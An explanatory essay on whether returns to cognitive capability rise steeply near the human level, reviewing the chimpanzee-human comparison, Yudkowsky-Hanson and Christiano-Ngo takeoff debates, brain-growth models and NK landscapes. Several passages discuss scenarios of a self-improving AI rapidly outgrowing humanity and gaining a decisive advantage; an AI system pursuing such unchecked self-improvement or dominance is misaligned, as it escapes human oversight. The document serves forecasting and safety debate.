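# Whether returns to cognitive capability rise steeply near human level

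## The question and the argument from apes to machines

Returns to capability are the extra achievement a mind gets from a given improvement in itself. They are steep where a small improvement brings a disproportionately large gain in achievement. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether returns are steep near the human level. The answer matters because steep returns would leave little time between the first AI that works about as well as a person and one that works far better than anybody. Much of the evidence comes from humans and chimpanzees, whose brains look similar despite a large difference in what the two species have accomplished.

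### Origin of the debate

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them in designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a still better one, and Good called this process an intelligence explosion. His argument doesn't specify how much improvement each round makes possible in the next. If every round brings half as much improvement as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the improvement from the first round.

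Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued over that quantity in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very suddenly. Hanson doubted that a small team could race ahead of everyone else, because most tools take thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky wrote an imaginary dialogue set in the distant past of the hominids, the human line after it split from that of the chimpanzees. In it, a sceptic holds that whatever hominids can do, chimpanzees will do 95 per cent as well. A believer suggests that the returns on brain complexity might be discontinuous. When the sceptic asks why, the believer says "Good question", then offers several guesses, from compound interest on childhood learning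 to a single missing component.

Five years after the debate, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the question as an economic one in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asking what return a mind gets when it invests its work in improving itself.

### The argument in four steps

The argument from apes to machines runs as follows.

1. Human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains.
2. Human achievements differ enormously from chimpanzee achievements.
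3. Therefore returns to capability are steep somewhere between the chimpanzee and the human being.
4. Therefore an AI that comes near the human level will be far beyond it after a little more improvement.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the two species have similar brains because they share 95 per cent of their genetic material and their lines parted only a few million years ago. Yudkowsky and Soares add anatomical evidence in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They say that both brains have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and that humans have no special module for engineering that would explain the trips to the Moon.

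The step from brains to steep returns assumes that the small difference between chimpanzee and human brains caused the large difference in achievement, rather than something that accumulated outside any one brain. The conclusion about AI also assumes that returns stay steep above the human level, and that engineers improving machines face the same kind of capability landscape that evolution did. This landscape describes how hard each further gain in ability is to reach, and how much benefit it brings, along the way from simple minds to advanced ones. The argument extrapolates from the slope between two points on it, chimpanzees and humans.

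Yudkowsky's own 2013 argument does not require steep returns. He thought the curve relating cumulative selection pressure to intelligence was "linear or moderately superlinear", and a straight line is not steep in the sense used here. The acceleration in his account comes from feedback. Selection pushed hominid brains from outside at a roughly steady rate, whereas a self-improving AI would move along the same curve at a speed set by its own growing ability. So a critic who shows that returns near the human level are proportionate would refute the four steps above but not the feedback argument. Yudkowsky and Soares treat feedback as only one of several ways in which a little more of the same could produce a very different result.

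### From resources to ability, and from ability to results

The word "returns" covers two relationships: how resources affect ability, as when a larger brain improves reasoning, and how ability affects results, as when better reasoning leads to more food, more offspring or a working rocket. Yudkowsky separates them when he discusses evolution, where a larger brain must first improve thinking, which must then lead to more descendants. Great intelligence does not guarantee many descendants, since the mathematician John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's usual example of extreme intelligence, had one child.

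In AI, the first link, from resources to ability, can be measured fairly exactly. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, software repeatedly runs the model on examples or practice tasks, scores its output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next score. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare models. A graph of benchmark scores against training compute therefore shows how ability changes with resources, but not what that ability is worth to a laboratory or a firm.

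Either link can be flat while the other is steep. The first link is clearly flat for chess programs that search through possible moves. If each position allows thirty moves, looking one move further ahead takes thirty times the computing, so search depth grows only linearly as computing grows exponentially. As an example of a steep second link, Carl Shulman, in a guest post in the 2008 debate, imagines software copies of human brains competing to rent scarce hardware. A slightly more productive copy can outbid the rest and take nearly the whole market. The second link can also be flat. In a pessimistic scenario that Yudkowsky sketches, engineers build an AI as able as von Neumann, but it does much less interesting work than he did because the easy discoveries are gone.

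Returns can be steep when measured against ability but diminishing when measured against compute. Suppose that every tenfold increase in training compute adds one point of ability, and that every point of ability doubles what the model achieves. Achievement then grows exponentially with ability, but only as compute to the power 0.3, so a hundred times the compute brings four times the results. One forecaster could report steep returns and another diminishing ones, and both would be right. The comparison with chimpanzees is especially prone to this confusion because it relates brains to cities and rockets without measuring the ability that connects them.

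### Three sources of the human advantage

People's lead over apes may come from brain size, inherited algorithms, or learned content. Brain size here means the amount of neural hardware. Inherited algorithms are the ways of processing information that genes build into a brain, apart from its size. Learned content is the skills and knowledge that a person acquires in life, mostly from other people.

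Yudkowsky estimated that the human brain is about four times the size of the chimpanzee's, but he thought size explained little of the difference in ability. He wrote that the differences "are almost certainly algorithmic", reasoning that evolution can change the size of an organ quickly when selection favours it. If a fourfold enlargement of the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, had been enough to produce humans, they would probably have evolved much sooner. This argument is an inference from how long evolution took, and it doesn't identify any particular algorithm.

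In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares lean more towards size. They call the human brain a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware, and say that AI might need only a model three or four times larger, or might equally need a new design and a decade of research. Three or four times is a small increase by the industry's standards. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. That is an increase of roughly a thousandfold, or five quadruplings, in four years. Parameters are not neurons, but if each quadrupling brought a leap like the one from chimpanzee to human, there should have been five such leaps in that time.

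Learned knowledge makes it still harder to assign credit. Yudkowsky points out that any share of the Moon landing due to language, writing and a large population cannot also be due to the power of the individual brain. But he counters that chimpanzees able to pass skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never learn linear algebra. The knowledge needs a brain capable of holding it, so the shares do not simply add up.

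The three sources have different consequences for AI. A company can buy size, but it has to discover algorithms, and nobody knows how long that will take. It can largely copy learned content, because developers train language models on what people have already written.

### The choice of units

The size of a step, and so the steepness of a curve, depends on the unit of measurement. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, for example, the blogger Scott Alexander (2017) uses the encephalization quotient, which relates an animal's brain size to its body size and sometimes predicts how clever the animal is. His figures are 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans.

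| Step | By subtraction | By ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse to chimpanzee | 2.0 | 5 times |
| Chimpanzee to human | 5.0 | 3 times |

The step from chimpanzee to human is two and a half times the step from mouse to chimpanzee when measured by subtraction, but the smaller of the two when measured by ratio. One of Alexander's readers proposed using logarithms, which give the same order as ratios. Alexander did not know which measure to prefer, and the choice cannot be settled from the figures. Returns look steep on the ratio measure, because a modest change in the brain brought rockets, whereas on subtraction the largest change in the series brought the largest result, which is unsurprising.

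The claim that human and ape brains are similar has the same weakness. They have similar parts and genes, and the species diverged fairly recently. But the human brain is about four times as large by volume, which few people would call a small difference.

Achievement also needs a unit of measurement. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the course of AI, objects in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that evolution does not appear to have been selecting for the things people excel at. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) Evolution rewarded the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially, and by that measure it is unclear that humans are disproportionately far above earlier hominids. The gap is enormous when achievement is measured by spacecraft. That gap is still real, and people who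 worry about AI have good reason to care more about spacecraft than about short-term prosperity among hominids. But the steepness of returns depends on how capability and achievement are measured, and a claim about returns that specifies neither measure is too vague to test.

### Three readings of the gap

On one reading, returns are steep near the human level and stay steep above it. Yudkowsky knows of no reason why building a better mind should suddenly become harder just past the human level, and he takes the many failures of human reasoning as a sign that there is plenty of room for improvement. If he is right, small improvements to an AI near the human level should keep bringing outsized gains.

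The capability landscape may instead be irregular, with easy and hard stretches in no pattern. In that case, human ancestors happened on an easy stretch, and an engineer cannot infer from their luck whether the next stretch will be easy. Some of Yudkowsky's remarks in the 2008 debate support this view. He described the rise of hominids as a cascade, in which one improvement opened the way to another, but added that he was generalising from "a sample size of one" and that cascades seem very difficult to predict.

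Most of the gap may instead lie in learned content, particularly cumulative culture, which is knowledge that people improve over generations beyond what one individual could invent alone. A single human brain would then be only moderately better than a chimpanzee's, and the returns to improving a brain would look steep only because each person builds on centuries of other people's work. Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of what this implies for AI, granting that language and science may have been thresholds for humans but not for machines, which had some knowledge of both from the start.

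### What the answer changes for forecasts

Yudkowsky compares the possible futures to a nuclear chain reaction, in which the multiplication factor k is the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. The first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, ran at k = 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes; at 0.9994 it would have died out. For AI, k is the number of further units of improvement that one unit leads to. If k is below one, the process dies out and life goes on much as before. If k is slightly above one, AI adds gradually to the work of the whole economy and growth speeds up. Hanson has predicted that the world economy will double every month to every year, which is fast but gives people some chance to react. If k is well above one and each round of improvement is short, a single system could outgrow everybody else before they respond.

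Steep returns make the last of these more likely, and they matter even without self-improvement because they leave people less warning. Alexander gives the extreme example of an AI that takes a decade to advance from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee, then goes from the level of an ordinary person to Einstein's overnight. AI Impacts, which is not convinced that such a jump is coming, suggests that plans built around one party gaining a decisive advantage, or around a single all-important deployment, make sense only if a large jump is likely. Yudkowsky and Soares think that machines smarter than people would be fatal however quickly they were developed, so they think thresholds affect only how early people must act.

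Even very steep returns would not be enough for whoever achieved them first to dominate the world. Hanson observed in 2008 that chimpanzees could not copy a useful change in a hominid brain, because genes do not readily cross between species, whereas human inventions spread to rivals through imitation and talk. He asked what would stop AI innovations from spreading in the same way. Yudkowsky thought AIs were unlikely to trade improvements with one another, and replied that even if they did, humans could not install a better cortical algorithm. Such trade might let rival AIs keep up with one another, but unaided people would still fall behind all of them.

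## What the growth of the human brain says about returns to intelligence

Energy that an animal uses for thinking is unavailable for fighting infection or feeding its young, yet the human line evolved brains about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky treats this growth as evidence about returns to intelligence, since selection would probably not have kept favouring larger brains if extra thinking had stopped helping animals survive and reproduce. The growth is good evidence against sharply diminishing returns, but much weaker evidence for steep ones.

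### The argument from energy

Cells get energy from a molecule called ATP, which any organ can use. If one more unit of ATP leads to more surviving offspring when used in the immune system than in the brain, mutations that move energy from the brain to the immune system will spread until an extra unit has the same benefit in either place. Economists call the benefit from one more unit the marginal return. Yudkowsky assumes that the marginal returns on ATP are roughly equal across the organs of any species near evolutionary equilibrium.

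The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed the same thinking for 19 per cent. If the animal already outwits the deer it hunts, further thinking brings no more meat, so the saved energy is more useful elsewhere and the brain shrinks. Yudkowsky compares this to a house that is already bright enough, whose owner buys efficient bulbs, keeps the same brightness and spends less on lighting. But if further thinking would still help the animal, the mutation makes each unit of brain more valuable, and both the brain and its energy use can grow. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total use.

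Growth could also stop because extra neurons no longer improve thinking. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a meal needs a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes one unit of labour. The first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, the third three, and so on. Nine meals take 54 units. Even if buns became free, 54 units would not make ten meals, because ten hot dogs alone take 55. Similarly, a better algorithm for one part of the brain helps little if another part scales badly.

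Hominid brains grew, and Yudkowsky thinks their algorithms improved at the same time. He concludes that larger brains must have made hominids think noticeably better, and that thinking better must have given them noticeably more descendants.

Yudkowsky also points out that the evolution from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* took better algorithms and a brain a few times larger, not a hundred times larger. This rules out the most extreme version of some sceptics' view that every equal step in intelligence requires multiplying the hardware, so that progress soon becomes unaffordable. Hardware requirements could still grow exponentially. If each comparable step took another quadrupling, three more steps would need 64 times the hardware.

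Yudkowsky writes that the fourfold growth of the brain "unfortunately tells us very little quantitatively" about what a larger brain achieves with unchanged algorithms, because the algorithms changed too. It is also unclear whether the growth stopped for lack of benefit. Large heads make childbirth dangerous, which would explain why no one has a triple-sized head even if such a head would make a person superintelligent. However, some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Yudkowsky infers that selection has not strongly favoured larger brains in very recent times, and allows that returns may have levelled off.

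### A constructed model of brain growth

A small model shows how much the growth can establish. It is an invented illustration, and its numbers are not estimates of anything in hominid history. Let n be brain size and A the efficiency of the brain's algorithms, so that A n is the total amount of thinking. Thinking brings a benefit in offspring of (A n)^b, and each unit of brain costs c. Selection favours the brain size that maximises

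(A n)^b − c n

The exponent b lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly returns diminish. Doubling the amount of thinking multiplies the benefit by 1.41 if b is 0.5, but only by 1.07 if b is 0.1.

At the best size, a little more brain adds as much benefit as cost, so b A^b n^(b−1) = c. Brain size n therefore grows in proportion to A^(b/(1−b)). The exponent b/(1−b) is positive for every b between 0 and 1, so better algorithms always enlarge the brain, even where returns diminish very fast. The value of b affects only how much the algorithms must improve to produce a given enlargement.

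| Value of b | Gain in A needed for a fourfold brain | Resulting gain in benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 262,000 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 1.17 times | 4 times |

The benefit rises fourfold in every row because the total cost of the best-sized brain, c n, always equals b times the benefit, so brain size and benefit grow by the same factor. A biologist who knew exactly how much the brain had grown and how many more offspring it had brought still couldn't tell which row described the species. But the rows differ enormously in how much the benefit rises when algorithms improve. With b at 0.1 a vast improvement brings a modest gain, with b at 0.5 the gain is proportionate, and with b at 0.9 an improvement of 17 per cent quadruples the benefit. To tell the rows apart, the biologist would need to know how much the algorithms improved, which can't be measured from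 skulls.

The exponent also combines the effect of hardware on thinking with the effect of thinking on the number of offspring. A value of 0.5 could mean that the first effect is weak and the second strong, or the reverse. An AI developer who wants to know how much thinking will improve with more hardware needs to know the first effect by itself.

If the benefit has a ceiling, we can replace (A n)^b with 1 − exp(−A n), which levels off at 1. The best brain size is then ln(A/c)/A. It rises with A until A reaches 2.718c, where thinking brings about 63 per cent of its maximum benefit, and then falls, as in the house with efficient bulbs. During the rise, multiplying A by about two and a half is enough to quadruple the brain. The growth of hominid brains therefore rules out saturation while they were growing, but it is compatible with a ceiling not far above the benefit already reached, and it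 does not establish that returns are steep.

The brain can also grow without any improvement in its algorithms. If b is 0.5, halving the burden of supporting brain tissue quadruples the best brain size, and so does doubling the benefit from any given amount of thinking. Richer food could reduce the burden, and fiercer social competition could increase the benefit. This matters for the Jevons argument, which starts from more efficient algorithms. If the human brain is a larger but only slightly upgraded version of the chimpanzee's, as Yudkowsky and Soares later put it, either b was high or something other than algorithms drove much of the growth.

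### How steady selection was

Returns can also be estimated from how long hominid evolution took. Yudkowsky argues that if each gain in intelligence had been much harder to reach than the last, later stages should have taken much longer than earlier ones. He puts 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. Evolution also worked by mutation and recombination throughout, with no new mechanism as important as sexual reproduction. He summarizes this as steady selection pressure that brought significant gains.

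He raises the obvious objection that the three species are just named points in the fossil record, and that nothing shows the two steps between them were equally large. He answers, with what he admits is some hand-waving, that tools, campfires, throat shapes and brain sizes seem to follow a straight line or one that curves moderately upwards.

The claim that selection pressure was steady is also doubtful. The more hominids did with their brains, the more competition among them would have depended on brains, and Yudkowsky thinks that selection on intelligence almost certainly intensified as a result. If so, proportionate returns would produce faster progress per million years, and he accepts that nobody can strongly conclude that improvements became easier to find. His detailed analysis thus supports the claim that returns held up as selection grew stronger. This is a weaker claim than the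 phrase "steady pressure" suggests, and it does not support steep returns.

Yudkowsky considers the possibility that selection on brains became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*, which could have concealed sharply diminishing returns. Stronger selection cannot speed everything up equally, because some genes are useful only in the presence of others. If gene B helps only animals that carry gene A, selection cannot favour B much until A is common, and a gene that depends on both cannot spread much until both are common. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, and he thinks this is why human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains even if selection on them was intense.

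He also sets a lower limit on the value of each mutation. A new mutation that raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the population size. In a population of 500,000, a mutation worth 3 per cent has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. If the benefits had become tiny, mutations would have spread so rarely and slowly that evolution would nearly have stopped.

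This limit is real but loose. A mutation that gave a 0.3 per cent advantage in offspring would have a 0.6 per cent chance of spreading through the population and would take 8,750 generations to do so. In 300,000 generations, about 34 such mutations could spread one after another, and many more could if they spread at the same time. A tenfold fall in the return per mutation therefore seems possible. The limit also applies to gains in offspring, not gains in thinking, and Yudkowsky describes how the two can differ. If everybody wants the cleverest-seeming mate, a trivial advantage in intelligence brings a disproportionate reward in offspring. An AI working on a scientific problem gets no such reward for being slightly better.

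His last piece of evidence is that humans have no close competitors. Many species are poisonous, and no single one has displaced the rest. If returns to intelligence diminished strongly, he would expect several species to be similarly close in intelligence, and chimpanzees should have had time to begin stringing words together while hominids were slowly developing full grammar. One problem with this argument is that the first species able to ask why it has no close competitors will probably have none. The argument also assumes that selection was pushing chimpanzees towards language, which his best-known critic rejects.

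### What evolution was selecting for

Chimpanzees gain almost nothing from a talent for physics. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, based his reply on this point in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". (Takeoff is AI's progress from modest ability to abilities far beyond those of humans.) The AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes the argument at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

Christiano argues that the tasks a chimpanzee faces are largely independent of the abilities that later made humans so successful. If so, simple changes that selection never favoured might make chimpanzees much better at designing technology or accumulating culture. Selection cannot favour a skill for benefits that will appear only thousands of generations later. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even if their group gains greatly. On this account, when circumstances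 changed and such skills became advantageous, simple improvements were available and technological ability rose very fast, but there was no jump in what evolution had actually been selecting for.

Unlike evolution, AI developers want useful systems at every stage. If a simple change makes a weak system much more useful, Christiano expects someone to make it early. An AI with the raw capacity of a chimpanzee would then be far more useful than a chimpanzee, and progress from there to the human level would be fairly smooth.

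In the model above, doubling the benefit from a given amount of thinking quadruples the size of the brain if b is 0.5, so the same shift in what selection rewards could account for all of the growth. If it did, the size of the shift would be evidence about the history of the African savannah, but would give an AI developer very little evidence about how hard it is to build minds.

AI Impacts makes the same objection to the argument from apes to machines, which it calls the "hominid variation" argument. It adds that, if the objection is right, selection for human-like success should be able to produce creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that are like people but somewhat worse. Nobody can run that experiment on apes, so the prediction is untested and can't count as evidence for the theory it is deduced from.

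A related argument, which AI Impacts calls brain scaling, attributes the human advantage mainly to brain size and infers that more hardware will bring disproportionate gains in AI. AI Impacts replies that if hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they reached any given ability level. A sudden jump would require the opportunity to appear suddenly, for instance through a new algorithm that made good use of existing hardware. This reply applies Yudkowsky's reasoning about energy to a budget, since a developer, like a species near equilibrium, keeps adding hardware until more is no longer worthwhile. It is a reason to doubt a sudden jump, but steep returns could still arrive as fast as developers could raise money.

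AI Impacts would reconsider its view if individual humans turned out to be far better than apes at abilities that evolution plausibly selected for, or if individual ability, rather than the sharing of inventions, accounted for most of human success. It also wants to know how brain size relates quantitatively to particular skills.

Christiano offers an ordinary explanation of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. If it is right, the gap is weak evidence either way, so his argument does not show that returns to intelligence are gentle. He adds that how much we can learn from the gap depends on how plausible the explanation was beforehand. Suppose the explanation makes a large gap certain, and that someone who had not yet heard of humans and chimpanzees would have given the explanation a 25 per cent chance and steep returns a 10 per cent chance. The chance of a large gap was then at least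 25 per cent, so learning of it can raise the probability of steep returns to 40 per cent at most.

### Whether developers overlook simple improvements

Ngo splits Christiano's reply into two questions: whether there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. He gives a 50 per cent chance of yes to the first and 30 per cent to the second, but warns that both questions are very hard to make precise. Christiano's reply holds only if both answers are yes, which has a probability of 15 per cent if the two are independent. Ngo still moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he thinks these arguments cover a small part of what matters.

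On the first question, he considers three explanations for why chimpanzees lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching. Christiano's explanation, that selection may not have favoured those skills directly, gets a probability of 45 per cent. The skills may also be of little use to an animal whose other abilities are well below human (40 per cent), or too complex for such an animal to evolve (15 per cent). Either of the last two would mean that the steep rise is a feature of the capabilities themselves rather than of what evolution selected for, and that developers could encounter it however carefully they chose which skills to develop.

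Small gains in copying accuracy could make culture abruptly more useful. If each learner copies a skill correctly nine times in ten, a chain of learners lasts about ten links on average. At 95 per cent, it lasts about twenty. Ngo takes this point from work by Lewis and Laland, and suggests that small improvements in memory or social skill could have made culture much more valuable by reducing errors. He argues against Christiano's explanation by observing that chimpanzees and other animals did evolve altruistic behaviour, even though it too benefits others at the individual's expense. But he also finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills, which would support the explanation.

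The second question is how competent AI researchers are. They dismissed neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in the book *Perceptrons*, but the method later proved very fruitful. Ngo also suspects that someone who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted that it would bring chimpanzees huge benefits.

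A late discovery matters more if computing has become cheap in the meantime. Suppose an insight doubles what each unit of computing achieves. It adds one unit's worth of results if the laboratory has one unit of computing at the time, and a hundred units' worth if the laboratory has a hundred. Ngo's best guess is that insights in AI now multiply the value of computing in this way. He thinks they used to replace computing instead, in which case the steady growth of computing would have smoothed over the gaps between discoveries.

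He has two further reasons to doubt that developers aim as well as Christiano supposes. First, they don't understand well how their networks work internally, so they can miss an important design idea. Second, they may be unable to specify the abilities they want. If they train a system on whatever demanding tasks are easiest to score and hope that the resulting skills carry over to other work, the skills they want are a side effect of what they select for, much as human skills were in evolution.

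Ngo also gives a reason to side with Christiano. An animal has to be competent at everything it needs to survive, whereas people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, so an AI with uneven abilities can be valuable long before it can do everything itself.

Yudkowsky's view of engineers also partly supports Christiano's position. In 2013 Yudkowsky argued that intelligence should be no harder for engineers to improve than for natural selection, since engineers can hold a whole design in mind and aim for it. Evolution almost never produces a freely rotating wheel, because the intermediate forms are hard to evolve, while people make wheels easily. Engineers with that advantage would progress faster than evolution, but they would also leave fewer simple improvements unused for long enough to cause a jump.

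### The exchange of 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered Christiano's "Takeoff speeds" point by point, then argued with him in a long online conversation, published as a transcript. They agree that a few genetic changes turned something like a chimpanzee into something that could go to the Moon, but they disagree about what to conclude from those changes.

Yudkowsky argues that there must be brain designs close to a chimpanzee's that work across a vastly wider range of problems, whether or not evolution selected for that range. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting other hominids produced brains that could also master nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy, which arose too recently for selection to have acted on them separately. He says chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of human "brain tech" but less than 10 per cent of the human effect on the environment. The 95 per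 cent is a figure of speech, since brain technology has no unit of measurement.

Yudkowsky also concedes that evolution was not selecting for generality, meaning competence across many unrelated fields, so generality should follow a somewhat different curve when developers do select for it. He cites GPT-3 and MuZero, a program that learned many Atari games, as having a broad but shallow competence unlike any animal's. He also finds it very plausible that AI will first become general with a simpler brain than chimpanzees had. But he denies that any of this makes the next steps smooth. Christiano had proposed a test for slow takeoff, that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky replies that a difference between evolution and engineering is no reason to expect that particular curve, and accuses Christiano of treating smoothness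 as a default that needs no evidence.

Christiano expects AI to progress smoothly because so much will be invested in it. He thinks big jumps are easy in fields that few people have worked on, and he attributes the sudden progress of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated leading Go players, to a large team taking over from individual programmers. By the time AI is transforming the world, he expects cumulative research spending to be in the trillions of dollars and the easy improvements to have been made already. He expects AI to first double the speed of AI research over perhaps a year, then again in six months, then in three. He also argues that any system that could improve itself explosively in a day would have had a predecessor, years earlier, that could have done it in a month.

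Yudkowsky answers that the decisive system might come from a part of the field where nobody had yet spent much. He adds that feedback can turn smooth inputs into abrupt outputs, as in a nuclear pile. By this point the disagreement is about whether the most important improvements lie where developers are already spending heavily, and the history of the brain cannot settle that.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to measure progress. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing a fixed task requires as methods improve, or how fast ratings rise in a game such as Go. Yudkowsky thought the computing measure would be interesting but might not bear on anything important. Christiano expected coding assistants, which were then very new, to start weak and improve steadily. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive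 leap within two years. Christiano complained that a forecast allowing both outcomes is hard to refute.

Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano, despite his own argument, still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects an analogy behind some arguments for a sudden jump in AI. According to the analogy, evolution improves brains slowly but created human learning, which improves what people can do much faster, and AI training will likewise create a faster process inside the AI. Pope accepts that the abilities of ancestral humans rose smoothly as their brains became larger or more efficient. But he thinks the improvement mattered little until culture let people pass on a vast amount of learning that had previously died with each individual. He doubts that AI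 research has any comparable untapped resource, on the order of a billionfold. If he is right, the growth of the brain raised ability gradually, and the steep gains came later, from culture.

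## Whether one large jump predicts another

Pope and Yudkowsky disagree less about the human jump than about what comes after it. Pope doubts that AI research will produce another gain that large, whereas Yudkowsky expects better minds to keep bringing large gains above the human level. Both views fit the one jump observed so far, because capability landscapes with quite different shapes could include it.

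### Three shapes of the capability landscape

Suppose the engineering effort needed to turn a chimpanzee's brain into a human one multiplied what an individual could achieve by a hundred. The gain from the same amount of effort again would depend on how returns change beyond the human level.

If returns stay steep, the next small gain in capability would again multiply achievement by roughly a hundred. An AI slightly better than the best people would then achieve far more than they do, and the next version would achieve far more than that AI.

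If there is a one-time threshold, the hundredfold gain came from acquiring a single thing, such as the ability to pass on knowledge, and no one can acquire it twice. The next improvement might only double achievement. An AI that lacked this thing could still jump when it acquired it, but the jump would end somewhere near the human level, and progress after that would be ordinary.

If returns to cognitive capability are irregular, the next improvement might multiply achievement by a hundred or by 1.1, and the human jump doesn't help predict which. Forecasters can at best estimate how often returns rise steeply, then study the particular AI systems that people are building.

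Arguments for a sudden takeoff often conflate a one-time threshold with a lasting steep slope in returns. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a passage in which the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests a critical threshold" and general intelligence is compared to a machine that becomes far more powerful once its last gear is in place. Adding the last gear is a one-time gain, so the comparison supports a sudden arrival at the human level but gives no reason to expect steep returns above it.

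### How far past the threshold people are

Yudkowsky sets out the case for a one-time threshold before rejecting it. The strongest candidate is communication. He imagines a civilization whose results depend on the largest body of thinking that its people can combine. As an invented example, suppose a hundred million people each contribute one unit of thinking, and each can build on a share p of everyone else's work. The combined total is about 1 + 100,000,000p units, which comes to one unit with no sharing, a million with 1 per cent sharing, and a hundred million with perfect sharing. The first percentage point multiplies the total by a million, while the other ninety-nine multiply it by only a hundred. People could therefore be barely over the threshold and already have most of the multiplicative gain.

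In the copying chains that Ngo describes, the largest gains instead come near perfect accuracy. Raising accuracy from 95 to 99 per cent lengthens a chain from twenty links to a hundred. So even if we know that people have crossed a threshold of communication, we can't infer from that how much they could still gain by communicating better. Yudkowsky also asks why the printing press seems to have brought larger returns than speech or writing, if one of those was the decisive step.

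Another candidate is generality. People can grasp concepts that chimpanzees can't represent at all, such as the number thirty-seven, and perhaps a mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* assumes a theorem to that effect. The idea is based on computer science, where any universal computer can simulate any other. Yudkowsky finds it weak, because someone who cannot understand linear algebra could, given endless time and paper, simulate von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra.

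A better version of the argument is that human powers of abstraction are enough to exploit everything useful that physics allows. All the future technologies people can imagine seem to lie within human understanding. Yudkowsky thinks this is weak evidence, and people probably couldn't imagine technologies beyond human understanding.

Yudkowsky is willing to believe that hominids crossed thresholds, but he doubts that a species this young is 99 per cent of the way over them rather than 10 per cent or 0.03 per cent. He doubts even more that every big threshold is in the past, since people can't expand onto new hardware, rewrite their own code or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error. These are good reasons to think that further gains exist, but they don't show that the gains would be as large as the one that separated humans from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky also concedes that growth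 records can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains.

### Irregularity and the NK model

The biologist Stuart Kauffman devised the NK model in the 1980s to study how evolution climbs fitness landscapes of varying roughness. A design has N parts, each in one of two states, so there are 2^N possible designs. The fitness of a design is the average of its parts' contributions, each a number between 0 and 1. A part's contribution depends on its own state and the states of K other parts, and the modeller draws it at random for each combination of those states.

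Two designs are neighbours if they differ in one part. Changing that part replaces its own contribution to fitness and those of the parts that depend on it. If each of the N parts depends on K others, the change replaces K + 1 contributions on average, so the correlation between the fitness of neighbouring designs is 1 − (K + 1)/N. For a design with twenty parts, the correlation falls from 0.95 when K = 0 to 0 when K = 19.

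| K | Contributions that change | Correlation between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 5 of 20 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 10 of 20 | 0.50 |
| 19 | 20 of 20 | 0 |

When K is 0, the landscape has a single peak, which evolution can reach from anywhere by improving one part at a time. No single change can raise fitness by more than one twentieth, so there are no large jumps. When K is 19, every neighbour's fitness is a fresh random draw. A design has a 1 in 21 chance of beating all twenty of its neighbours, so about 50,000 of the million or so designs are local peaks where evolution could get stuck.

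Large jumps happen on the roughest landscape, but each one makes the next less likely. A design fitter than 90 per cent of all designs has a one-in-ten chance that any given neighbour is better. If evolution moves to a random better neighbour, the new design will on average be fitter than 95 per cent of designs, which halves the chance. A large jump is still evidence that K is high, and so that large jumps are common from other starting points, but it isn't a reason to expect another one straight away.

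Minds would resemble a low-K case if a designer could improve one faculty without disrupting the others, so that better memory helped existing vision and speech. Adding neurons to an unchanged design might also be a low-K change. Minds would resemble a high-K case if their faculties had to fit one another closely. Language, for example, needs memory, hearing, breath control and an interest in what others are thinking, and improving one of these may be useless until the others improve too.

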